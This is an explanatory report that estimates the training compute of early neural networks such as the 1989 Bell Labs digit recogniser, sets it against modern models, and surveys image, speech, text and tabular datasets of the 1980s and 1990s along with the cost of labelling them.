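# Training data and computing power in the 1980s and 1990s compared with modern AI

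## What is compared, and how the computation of a training run is estimated

Neural networks are computer programs that learn most of their behaviour from examples and get very little from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have trained them in much the same way since the 1980s, but on a much larger scale now. In 1989 a group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes, using 7,291 small grey images. The training took three days on one Sun workstation. Companies now train the largest language models on trillions of words, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months.

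This report compares early and modern AI by the amount of training data and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Data is fairly easy to compare, since researchers usually report how many examples they had. Compute is harder because few researchers in the 1980s reported it. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes its digit-recognition network down to the individual connections but does not give the total number of operations. Readers can estimate that total by counting the operations the network's design requires or by multiplying the machine's speed by the time it ran, and the paper gives enough detail to try both.

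### What a training run does

The digit network takes in an image of 16 by 16 pixels, represented as 256 numbers between −1 and 1. It has ten output units, one for each digit, and three layers of units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and its own constant, called a bias, and puts the sum through an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first.

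An example is one image together with the right answer. For each example, the program runs the numbers forward through the layers to get the ten outputs. It then compares these with the right answer and works back from the output to the input, calculating for every weight whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error. This is called backpropagation. The program moves each weight a little in the better direction and goes on to the next image. One run through the whole training set is called a pass, or in many papers an epoch. LeCun and colleagues made 23 passes through 7,291 images, so the network processed an image 23 × 7,291 = 167,693 times.

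A language model trains in the same way on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts the next token at each position. Each token is therefore a separate training example, which is why people measure text datasets in tokens.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Total computation is counted in FLOP and speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Computer makers in the 1980s mostly advertised a different measure of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction can be any elementary step of a program, such as fetching a number from memory, and need not involve arithmetic.

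### Counting the operations

A connection carries the output x of one unit to another unit through a weight w. Going forward, the program multiplies w by x and adds the result to the receiving unit's running sum. This multiply-add counts as two FLOP. Some measuring software counts it as one because many processors do it in a single instruction, and this difference alone can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, counts two in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, as chip makers do when they state their chips' speeds. LeCun and colleagues also counted two in 1989, when they described a signal-processing chip that does 12.5 million multiply-adds per second as a chip of 25 million FLOP/s.

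Going backward, the program needs two things from each connection. Write d for the error signal at the receiving unit, that is, how much the network's error changes when that unit's sum changes. The correction to the weight is proportional to d × x, and the program adds this to a running total of corrections. The unit below needs an error signal too, so that the calculation can carry on down to the next layer. To get it, the program adds up d × w over all the connections that leave that unit. Both are multiply-adds. The backward calculation thus costs four FLOP per connection where the forward one costs two, and the whole comes to six, or three times the forward cost:

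training compute ≈ 6 × multiply-adds per example × examples × passes

The digit network has 64,660 connections. A thousand of these are biases, which leaves about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. Multiplying that by 6 and by the 167,693 image presentations gives about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 64 billion operations.

The factor of six is a rule of thumb, and the digit network departs from it in two ways. First, the lowest layer has no units beneath it that need an error signal, so its backward pass takes only half the usual computation. Second, the program changed the weights after every image. Modern programs usually change them once per large batch of examples, which makes the computation for the change negligible per example. For small batches, Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass through an ordinary layer takes three times as much computation as the forward pass, though the extra is again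 negligible in layers where many connections share a weight. Applying both corrections layer by layer gives a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about 7 per cent less than the rule gives.

The method of adjusting the weights is a larger source of uncertainty. LeCun and colleagues used a version of Newton's method, which sets the size of each weight's step using the curvature of the error (its second derivative). Estimating the curvature requires another backward calculation, which takes roughly as much computation as the ordinary one. If the program did this for every image, the total rises by two thirds, to about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If it did this only occasionally, for a sample of images, the total barely changes. So 6.4 × 10¹⁰ could be too low, but by less than a factor of two.

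For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token. Parameters can then stand in for multiply-adds, and the rule takes its best-known form:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developers train on the text more than once, the tokens count each time. This method is convenient because it needs only two numbers, which developers publish more often than a description of the model's layers.

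Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train the Transformer, the 2017 network design from which today's language models descend. Its layer-by-layer count gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to run one token forward. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the forward computation for all these tokens by three gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred million times the total for the digit network. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40 per cent more. The difference comes from the word embeddings, tables in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. By Epoch AI's count, they contain 62 million of the parameters, and a lookup requires no arithmetic.

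### Where the parameter count misleads

An error of forty per cent is tolerable, but the shortcut does much worse for the digit network. The network's two lower layers are convolutional, which means that units covering different parts of the image share the same weights. Each set of 25 weights covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the first layer has twelve such sets. The reasoning was that a feature that matters in one corner of a digit probably matters elsewhere too, and that a network with fewer free parameters needs fewer examples. Sharing greatly reduces the number of parameters but leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, since each unit still does its own multiplications.

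| Layer of the 1989 digit network | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (convolutional) | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer (convolutional) | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output layer | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of presentations gives 9.8 × 10⁹ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than six. For the same paper, the group also trained a plain network with one hidden layer of 40 units, in which every connection had its own weight. It had 10,690 parameters, slightly more than the convolutional network, but needed only about a sixth of the arithmetic per image. It misread 8.1 per cent of the test digits, compared with 5.0 per cent for the convolutional network. Because networks with similar numbers of parameters can differ this much in compute, it is safer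 to base the estimate on the number of connections.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, also reuse their weights at every step, so one has to multiply by the length of the sequence as well as the number of sequences.

For mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, the formula gives too high a figure if every parameter is counted. Part of such a model consists of many parallel blocks, the experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the organisation's database of models, therefore counts only the active experts. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, counting the full trillion gives a figure 20 times too high. The formula also leaves out the work a Transformer does to compare tokens with one another, because this involves no parameters. This omission is a smaller problem,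 but it grows with the length of the text.

Reinforcement learning fits the formula least well. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing a token takes a forward calculation, about 2 FLOP per parameter, before any training on it. A token that the model produces once and trains on once therefore takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, rather than the formula's 6. Each token in an attempt that the developers discard takes about 2 FLOP per parameter but doesn't appear in the training examples. In games and robotics, the simulator can also take up a good part of the computing time without doing any of the network's arithmetic. To estimate such a run, one would have to know how many attempts the model made as well as how many it learned from.

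### Timing the machine

When nobody outside knows the design of a network, or when it is too complicated to add up, the hardware offers another way in:

training compute ≈ number of processors × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is what a processor would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, Dongarra (1993) calls it "sort of a 'speed of light'" for a given computer and calculates it without running a program. The Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the time, could finish one addition and one multiplication in every 6-nanosecond cycle, which gives a peak of 333 million FLOP/s per processor and 2,667 million for a machine with eight. Dongarra also lists speeds measured on real programs. The eight-processor Cray reached 275 million FLOP/s, a tenth of its peak, on a small set of equations with standard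 code that nobody was allowed to change. It reached 2,144 million, or 80 per cent of its peak, on a larger set with code that its users had tuned by hand.

This share is the utilisation, and as the Cray shows, it depends on the program and the problem at least as much as on the machine. The causes of low utilisation are still the same: numbers have to travel from memory, which has sped up less than arithmetic has, and processors that share a job spend time waiting for each other's results. In Epoch AI's measurements, most networks reached between 30 and 75 per cent on a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training). For runs that spread over many chips, Epoch AI suggests in its guide assuming 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks, while its newer documentation gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. The reported figures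 collected in the guide run from 25 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to 62 per cent for GSPMD, the software Google used to train its LaMDA model, which reached 56.5 per cent. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation in the largest runs has been rising, but described the data as poor.

As a modern example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 picture-generating model Image GPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia GPU with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s when using 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and a utilisation of 0.3 gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed both the utilisation and the use of 16-bit numbers, since OpenAI stated neither.

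The estimate for the digit network can be checked against the speed of the machine used, a Sun-4/260. If 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP took three days, the average speed was about 250,000 FLOP/s. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Price List Dec88* (1988) lists the machine among "supercomputing workstations" and rates it at 10 MIPS, as Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) did for the whole family at its launch. MIPS does not measure floating-point speed, but figures for neighbouring models give some idea of it. Dongarra's earlier edition of the same tables, from the mid-1980s, gives 0.40 million FLOP/s for the older Sun-3/160 with an add-on board for floating-point arithmetic. *San Francisco Product Introduction* (1989), an account of a Sun product launch, gives 2.6 million for the later Sun-4/300 series. The Sun-4/260 very likely falls between the two, in which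 case the training run averaged between a tenth and six tenths of the speed the machine could reach when solving equations.

The count passes this check, which is loose but would have revealed an error of a factor of a hundred.

During those three days, LeCun and colleagues also used the workstation to measure the error on the training images and on 2,007 test images after each pass. If the program ran all 9,298 images through the network afresh each time, this took another 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, none of which counts as training compute. With the most expensive version of the curvature estimate included, the machine would have done about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations in total, an average of about 520,000 FLOP/s. A Sun-4 could plausibly have sustained that rate, but the older Sun-3 could not.

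The signal-processing chip is easier to assess because its peak speed is on record. The group used it to read digits after training. It read more than 30 digits per second at 128,000 FLOP each, which is a little under 4 million FLOP/s, or about 15 per cent of its peak of 25 million.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is hard to guess. For a few models it had enough information to make the estimate both ways, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used this comparison to set the margin of error in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 systems going back to 1952. They multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to see how much the uncertainty affected their trend lines.

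An uncertainty of a factor of two either way seems fair for models with published training details, such as the digit network, but it is too narrow for many others. Epoch AI now grades the estimates in its database by the range that should contain the true value 90% of the time: within a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Not knowing the utilisation still leaves an estimate in the "confident" grade, because the plausible values are close together. Other missing details add more uncertainty. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

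When even rumours are lacking, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's scores. These estimates can't be used to show that more compute leads to better scores, and Epoch AI warns against doing so.

Error margins do not cover plain mistakes. The table of layers in Epoch AI's guide gives the number of operations in a convolutional layer as about 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S², where H and W are the height and width of the input, C is its number of channels, K is the width of the filter, D is the number of filters and S is the spacing between neighbouring positions. For the first layer of the digit network, this formula gives 38,400 FLOP, which is consistent with the number of connections in the paper, excluding biases. But the guide's worked example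 and the table in the newer documentation have H² × W² in place of K² × H × W. This makes the result for the digit network's first layer ten times too high. In the worked example, an imaginary network that takes in sequences of 400-by-400 images, the result is 6,400 times too high for one layer and about 700 times too high for the whole training run. It is impossible to tell from the formula alone whether the mistake affected the database, but it is a good reason to check any single estimate against the hardware, as Epoch AI itself advises.

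Researchers rarely train a network only once. They try different sizes and settings, and some runs fail. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, mostly because papers seldom report the others, and Epoch AI's guide recommends the same. LeCun and colleagues mention that they also tried networks with fewer feature maps (groups of units that share weights) and various fully connected networks, so their workstation must have done a good deal more than the 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations estimated for the final run. These estimates therefore measure the computation needed to repeat a result once the method is known. Finding the result took more computation, and for most systems, old or new, nobody outside the project knows how much.

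### Instructions, bits and operations

The speeds of many machines of the 1980s and 1990s were given in MIPS, which has no fixed conversion into FLOP/s. People complained about the unit even then. When someone in an online discussion described the Sun-3/260 as a 4-MIPS machine, Martindale (1986), in *desktop super computers*, asked, "4 MIPS running what kind of instructions?" Speeds were commonly measured against the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer rated by convention at 1 MIPS. A machine that finished a test program ten times as fast counted as a 10-MIPS machine, however many instructions it executed. The usual test program, Dhrystone, contained no floating-point arithmetic.

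Published figures show that a machine's MIPS rating is a poor guide to its FLOP/s. The Sun-4/300 series had 16 MIPS and 2.6 million FLOP/s. Sun Microsystems' *Sun's announcement of 4/40*, from 1990, gives the SPARCstation IPC almost the same rating, 15.8 MIPS, but only 1.7 million FLOP/s on the same kind of equations. In Dongarra's earlier tables, the Sun-2/50 does 5,500 FLOP/s when it does floating-point arithmetic in software and 27,000 with a board made for the purpose, though the board would not have changed its speed on ordinary instructions. An estimate that converts MIPS into FLOP/s with a single factor is therefore likely to be wrong by a factor of two fairly often, and by much more for machines without floating-point hardware.

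FLOP also differ in precision, which depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number carries about 7, and an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values. Scientific computing in the 1980s usually required 64 bits, and Dongarra's speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic unless he notes otherwise. Neural networks need much less precision. Developers now train them mostly with 16-bit numbers, and some recent runs use 8-bit numbers for much of the multiplication.

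Shorter numbers are quicker to move and to multiply. The VAX 11/780 gained modestly from this, running at 0.14 million FLOP/s in what Dongarra calls full precision and 0.25 million in half precision. Half precision then meant 32 bits rather than today's 16. The gain is much larger on modern chips, because their designers have given most of the space to low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI averaged the peak speeds of the GPUs that appeared in papers from 2021 and got about 10 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, 65 trillion for 32-bit and 366 trillion for 16-bit. The same generation of hardware is therefore 35 times faster at 16 bits than at 64.

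Epoch AI does not adjust for any of this. It counts each operation as one, whatever its precision, and for some older programs that worked with whole numbers, it counts integer operations instead. One could argue that this overstates the computation in modern training runs relative to older ones, since a 64-bit multiplication is much more work than an 8-bit one. But if a network learns just as well from short numbers, one could also argue that the extra digits of the 1980s were wasted and that giving credit for them would be misleading. There doesn't seem to be a neutral way to convert between precisions. This matters when two machines or two runs are close together, but much less between 1989 and now, since a factor of 35 is about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the digit network and Image GPT are eleven apart.

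## The datasets of the 1980s and 1990s

Datasets in the 1980s and 1990s varied widely in size. A collection of labelled images usually had thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and a large speech collection had a few hundred hours of audio, while one group at IBM had more than half a billion words of text. The need for labels explains much of the difference. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the digit an image shows, and someone has to supply it before a network can learn from the example the way the digit network did.

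### Images

The Bell Laboratories group first used characters written by a dozen friends of the researchers, each in a box. Recognition programs soon read more than 99 per cent of the test characters correctly, so the group dropped the set as too easy and turned to the US Postal Service for digits from real envelopes. These became the 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images of 1989. At one byte per pixel, the training images take up 1.9 megabytes, slightly more than a floppy disk of the time could hold.

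In another paper on the same digits, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues added 2,549 printed digits to the training set and 700 to the test set, with different fonts in each. They warned that both sets contained many ambiguous or mislabeled digits. The original images are probably lost. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, he had to imitate them by shrinking digits from MNIST, a later collection.

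The handwriting in MNIST was collected by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, which had people fill in printed forms. NIST's Special Database 19, from 1995, has more than 800,000 images of single characters by about 3,600 writers, and roughly half of them are digits. MNIST draws on two earlier NIST releases. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one, and high-school students wrote those in the other, much less neatly. LeCun and his co-workers mixed digits from both to make a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The training set has eight times as many images as the 1989 training set and, because the images are larger, 25 times as many pixels.

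Pictures of anything other than characters were scarcer. FERET, a collection of faces that the US Department of Defense paid for between 1993 and 1996, has 14,126 images of 1,199 people, or about twelve per person. COIL-100, which Columbia University released in 1996, has 7,200 colour photographs of 100 objects. The researchers put each object on a turntable in front of a black background and took a picture every five degrees. The set therefore has 72 views of each object, but a network can learn little from it about how one cup differs from another.

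### Speech

Researchers measure speech collections in hours. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for most of the large American ones, and the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania has distributed them since 1992. In TIMIT, the best known of the early sets, 630 people each read ten sentences. The consortium's catalogue entry, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (1993), gives a total of about five hours.

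TIMIT's five hours of speech provide many training examples because the transcripts mark where each sound begins and ends. Speech recognisers usually cut a recording into frames ten milliseconds apart, so five hours gives 1.8 million frames, each labelled with its sound. By this count TIMIT has 30 times as many training examples as MNIST, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The next large project had people read the Wall Street Journal aloud. *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus*, by Paul and Baker, describes a plan to record 400 hours of speech (a corpus is a collection of text or speech prepared for research, and CSR stands for continuous speech recognition). The planning committee judged this too ambitious to record at once and started with a pilot of about 45 hours, which grew to 80 because the three recording sites recorded more than their share. Paul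 and Baker thought even the full 400 hours would probably be too little. They noted that most experiments still improved markedly with more training data, and described existing systems as suffering from "data-starvation". They also pointed out that young children hear far more speech than this before they can recognise even a modest vocabulary.

Researchers disagreed about how to use the 80 hours. Some wanted programs that worked for any speaker, and others wanted programs that learned a single voice well. The committee gave equal amounts of training data to three kinds of experiment, which Paul and Baker call an attempt to "share the shortage". Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* lists the recommended training sets: 7,240 utterances from 84 speakers, 600 sentences from each of 12 speakers, and 2,400 sentences from each of three speakers. A system trained on one of these sets so had only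 about a third of the training sentences.

For Switchboard, Texas Instruments recorded volunteers talking on the telephone, which is less tidy than read speech. A computer answered a call from one volunteer, rang another, gave both a topic such as fishing or the federal budget, and recorded the two voices on separate channels. *SWITCHBOARD*, the Linguistic Data Consortium's user's manual, lists about 2,430 conversations, with over 240 hours of speech and about 3 million words. Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, give about 260 hours for the same collection, so such figures are best treated as approximate.

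Towards the end of the 1990s, news programmes became the main source of new recordings. *1996 English Broadcast News Speech (HUB4)* (Graff, 1997) describes the first Broadcast News set, which has 104 hours from American television and radio. *1997 English Broadcast News Speech (HUB4)* (Fiscus, 1998) describes a supplement that adds 97 hours. *Issues in Corpus Creation and Distribution* (Cieri and Liberman, 2000) reports that the consortium recorded 634 hours of English in the first half of 1998 for TDT-2, a set for research on following news topics.

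### Text

The Brown Corpus, named after Brown University, was for decades the standard sample of American English. It has 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each, all from documents first printed in 1961. Its size depends on what counts as a word. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992) gives 1,014,312 tokens. The Penn Treebank includes the same extracts but has 1,172,041 tokens, 16 per cent more, presumably because it treats punctuation marks as separate tokens.

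The Penn Treebank was the main collection of English text with grammatical labels. Its makers at the University of Pennsylvania tagged every word with its part of speech and, for some of the text, drew trees showing how the words group into phrases. By November 1992, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz report, they had tagged 4,885,798 tokens and drawn trees for 2,881,188 of them. Most of the tagged text came from Dow Jones news stories. The rest included the Brown Corpus, Department of Energy abstracts, farming bulletins and sentences from IBM manuals. By the project's end in 1996, Marcus and Santorini report, the collection had about 7 million words of tagged text and 3 million words of text with simple trees.

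Collections without hand-made labels were much larger. The British National Corpus, which a group of publishers and universities completed in 1994, has 100 million words, 90% from written sources and 10% from speech. A computer program labeled each word's part of speech. Paul and Baker's project also had nearly three years of Wall Street Journal articles, which came to 47 million words after the researchers removed duplicate files. This count includes punctuation marks because some speakers read them aloud. Without them, the total is about 10% lower.

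IBM's researchers had by far the most. For their translation work they used Hansard, the record of debates in the Canadian Parliament, which appears in both English and French. By matching the two versions they got about 1.8 million pairs of sentences from which a program could learn how words translate. Hansard was also one of 18 sources that Brown and colleagues used in 1992 to estimate how predictable English is. The total was 582.755 million words, which the paper rounds to 583 million:

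| Source | Millions of words |
|---|---|
| United Press International | 203.8 |
| Depositions from a court case involving IBM | 93.2 |
| Canadian Parliament, 1973–1986 | 85.0 |
| Office correspondence from IBM and the oil company Amoco | 80.4 |
| Washington Post | 40.9 |
| Novels and magazines from the American Printing House for the Blind | 30.2 |
| Associated Press | 24.1 |
| Time Inc. magazines | 10.5 |
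| Two encyclopedias | 10.2 |
| Five smaller sources, among them the Sherlock Holmes stories | 1.6 |

Almost none of this text can have been typed for research. News agencies, court reporters and office workers had produced it on computers for their own work, and IBM only had to collect it.

The model that Brown and colleagues built from it was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences and involves no neural network. Theirs was a trigram model, which uses sequences of three. It takes the two preceding words, a and b, and estimates the probability that the next word is c as a weighted average:

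P(c | a, b) = λ₃ f(c | a, b) + λ₂ f(c | b) + λ₁ f(c) + λ₀ f₀

Here f(c | a, b) is the share of occurrences of the pair a b in the training text that were followed by c. The term f(c | b) is the corresponding share for b alone, f(c) is the overall frequency of c, and f₀ is the same small number for every word. The weights λ sum to one and depend on how common the preceding words are. Nearly all the weight goes to the first term after a common pair, but the counts for a rare pair are unreliable, so the estimate then relies more on the shorter sequences.

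A model of this kind can always benefit from more text. The vocabulary of 293,181 spellings allows 2.5 × 10¹⁶ three-word sequences, but a text of 583 million words can contain at most 583 million of them. Brown and colleagues therefore suggested collecting more text as a simple way to improve the result. Using more text was also practical because training consists mostly of counting. For each word, the program adds one to a few running totals. In contrast, even a small network with 10,000 connections does about 60,000 operations per example by the factor-of-six rule, and it usually goes through the examples many times.

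Neural networks of the time learned from far less text. One of the best known, the recurrent network that the psychologist Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, trained on about 27,000 words of artificial sentences. IBM's trigram model, two years later, trained on about 20,000 times as much text. The language models of the early 1990s that trained on hundreds of millions of words were n-gram models.

### Tables of records

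A fourth kind of data consists of tables, with one row per case and one column per measurement. In 1987 David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting such tables on a public server. His collection, the UCI repository, became the usual place to find data for testing a learning program. Many of its datasets are tiny. The best known, Iris, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. Letter Recognition, added in 1991, was large for its time, with 20,000 rows.

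The datasets that Irvine received in the late 1990s were much bigger. Adult, from 1996, has 48,842 rows, each describing a person in American census data. Covertype, from 1998, has 581,012 rows, each describing a patch of forest in Colorado. The data from the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, cover about 4.9 million connections on a simulated military network. No other labelled collection of the period had as many separate examples, unless one counts each frame of speech or word of text as an example.

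These tables could be so large because nobody had to label the rows one at a time. In Adult, a program has to predict income, which the people in the census data had already stated. The US Forest Service had already mapped the trees. The engineers who simulated the military network knew which connections were attacks because they had staged the attacks themselves.

### Labelled and unlabelled data

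Whether data counts as labelled depends on the task. Plain text contains the right answers for a model that predicts the next word, but for a program that learns to parse, the same text is unlabelled until someone adds a parse tree to each sentence. In 1992, IBM's training text had about 200 words for every parsed word in the Penn Treebank.

Whether speech data is labelled also depends on its use. *Switchboard-2 Phase I* (Graff, Canavan and Zipperlen, 1998) describes a collection of 3,638 five-minute telephone calls, about 300 hours, without transcripts. The collection is unlabelled for learning to turn speech into words. But the collectors made it for research on recognising speakers and knew who was speaking, so it is fully labelled for that purpose.

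Many collections were only partly labeled. Cieri and Liberman explain that for CallHome, a series of telephone collections in six languages, the consortium recorded over 200 half-hour calls per language but transcribed only the best ten minutes of each. Most of the calls in a sister project, CallFriend, still had no transcripts in 2000. Researchers at Brown University labeled text automatically, using a program to parse the three-year Wall Street Journal archive, which the consortium puts at 30 million words, fewer than Paul and Baker counted. This gave them ten times as much parsed text as the Treebank, but nobody corrected the program's mistakes.

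Researchers also did not always train a network on all of a large collection. MNIST has less than a tenth as many images as NIST's Special Database 19. Programs for the Wall Street Journal task normally trained on only part of the pilot recordings, and few groups outside IBM could have used IBM's 583 million words, because so much of the text was private. The 1989 digit network was unusual because it trained on its whole training set, which it went through 23 times.

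### Why the sets stayed small

Labelling took skilled people a long time. In an experiment by the Treebank project, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took 44 minutes per 1,000 words to assign parts of speech by hand. Correcting the output of a tagging program took them 20 minutes, and they disagreed with one another on 4.1 per cent of the words rather than 7.2 per cent. At the faster speed, the 4.9 million tokens of 1992 would take about 1,600 hours. Drawing trees was slower. Even with a parser to produce a first draft, annotators who had practised for some months managed about 700 to 750 words an hour. At that rate, the 2.9 million parsed tokens would take roughly 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Neither total includes training the annotators or checking their work.

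The shortage of labour affected what the labels contained. Marcus and colleagues simplified the parser's trees so that annotators could correct them faster, and didn't ask for finer distinctions than the parser made. They also reduced the number of tags for parts of speech and punctuation, from 87 simple tags in the Brown Corpus to 48 in the Treebank. One reason was that learning a tag statistically takes enough examples of it, and with many tags, a few million words would contain too few examples of the rare ones.

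The easiest way to get labeled speech was to have people read aloud. If a speaker reads a newspaper paragraph correctly, the paragraph serves as the transcript, whereas someone has to listen to spontaneous speech and type it out. Doddington explains that the committee knew read speech was less realistic but chose it for most of the training data, because a large amount of it would help more than a small amount of spontaneous speech. The committee kept most of the spontaneous speech for testing, where even a small amount is useful.

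Switchboard's costs included paying callers and transcribing their conversations. Most callers got $5 per call, so two callers on each of 2,430 calls cost around $24,000, or $100 per hour of conversation, before bonuses. For transcription, Texas Instruments copied each call onto cassette in three versions, one with both voices and one for each speaker. Court reporters typed about half the transcripts and temporary staff typed the rest. A program then checked the format, and people reviewed each transcript twice. The first transcripts still had error rates above 10 per cent, according to OpenSLR, a website that distributes speech data, and researchers at Mississippi State University revised them in the late 1990s. TIMIT, with only five hours of speech, reportedly cost $1.5 million in total.

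Karpathy argues that a larger training set would have reduced the errors on the 1989 digits, but somebody would have had to pay for the labels. Storage cannot have been the obstacle, since a CD-ROM holds about 650 megabytes, enough for 800,000 images of MNIST's size at one byte per pixel. Memory was a tighter limit. A program that stores each pixel as a 32-bit number needs 188 megabytes for the MNIST training images, more than most workstations of the 1990s had, though it could still read the images from disk a few at a time.

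Speech recordings strained the storage of the time. Switchboard takes up about one megabyte per minute, or 14 gigabytes in all, and filled 25 CD-ROMs, plus one for the transcripts. The recording system cut off long conversations, at first after ten minutes and later after five, with an apology that "our recording capacity is limited today". IBM's 583 million tokens of text also took up a lot of space. At an average of 4.1 characters per token, they come to 2.4 gigabytes even without the spaces, or nearly four CD-ROMs.

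Researchers also had to get the data to one another. The Treebank project issued its text on CD-ROM and offered some of it on cartridge tape to anyone who wrote to the university. UCI could put its tables on the internet because most were small. In 2000, Cieri and Liberman still considered the internet too slow for large quantities of sound or video. The consortium was waiting for DVD drives to become common enough to replace CD-ROMs.

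Permission to distribute text and recordings could be harder to get than the disks to store them. Distributors had to negotiate separately with each news agency, broadcaster and publisher. The British National Corpus was not available outside the European Union until its second edition, in 2001. An American law barred Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcasting service, from distributing its news within the United States, which kept broadcasts in dozens of languages from American researchers and from the consortium's members abroad. Congress made an exception in 1996. Early in 2000 the consortium began recording up to an hour a day in each language the service used, and expected to collect more than 14,000 hours, over 50 times the length of Switchboard.

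In the first trial of the Wall Street Journal task, in February 1992, some groups did not run their programs on all of the test material. Doddington attributes this partly to the "rather massive computational challenge" of the larger vocabulary and test set.

### The Linguistic Data Consortium

DARPA's way of running research made the shortage of shared data hard to ignore. The agency had stopped funding speech recognition in the mid-1970s and resumed around 1986 with a new method. Several teams worked on the same task with the same data, and a neutral body tested their programs by rules fixed in advance. At regular workshops, the teams had to explain what they had changed and how much it helped, so that the others could copy it. The method depended on every team having the data. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and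 Sharing* that many collections stayed with their creators, or reached others late and on inconsistent terms. They quote a 1993 paper in which Liberman and Godfrey warned that "not even the largest companies can easily afford enough" data and that universities and small companies might be shut out almost entirely.

According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Overview*, Charles Wayne, an official at DARPA, invited proposals for an organisation to acquire and distribute language data. The University of Pennsylvania won, and the consortium began work in 1992. DARPA's grant required the consortium to eventually support itself from fees and sales. Members pay a yearly fee and may keep using everything published in the years for which they have paid. In 2000 the fee was roughly the price of a new PC for a university and of a high-end workstation for a company. Cieri and Liberman put the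 company fee at about a tenth of the cost of creating an average medium-sized corpus. Non-members could buy single collections, though not always cheaply. ISLRN's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (2014), an entry in an international register of language data, gives a non-member price of $3,000.

For its first three years the consortium only distributed data. In 1995 it started to record telephone calls itself, because DARPA's programs needed more data than the existing suppliers could provide. By 2000 it had published 164 collections, of which 106 were speech, 48 were text and 10 were dictionaries for software to use, and nearly 1,000 organisations had used them. Sharing spread the cost of a collection over many users, which made larger collections possible, but somebody still had to transcribe each hour of conversation.

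### Sizes side by side

The table lists the main collections by kind, from small to large. Years are those of release or publication unless otherwise noted.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | |
| COIL-100 | 1996 | 7,200 images | Object and viewing angle |
| Postal digits | 1989 | 7,291 training and 2,007 test images | Digit |
| FERET | collected 1993–1996 | 14,126 images | Person |
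| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images | Digit |
| NIST Special Database 19 | 1995 | Over 800,000 images | Character |
| **Speech** | | | |
| TIMIT | 1993 (consortium's edition) | About 5 hours | Words and speech sounds |
| Wall Street Journal pilot | 1992 | 80 hours | Words |
| Broadcast News | 1997–1998 | 201 hours | Words |
| Switchboard | 1992–1993 | 240 to 260 hours | Words and speaker |
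| Switchboard-2 Phase I | 1998 | About 300 hours | Speaker only |
| TDT-2, English part | 1999 | 634 hours | Words and news topics |
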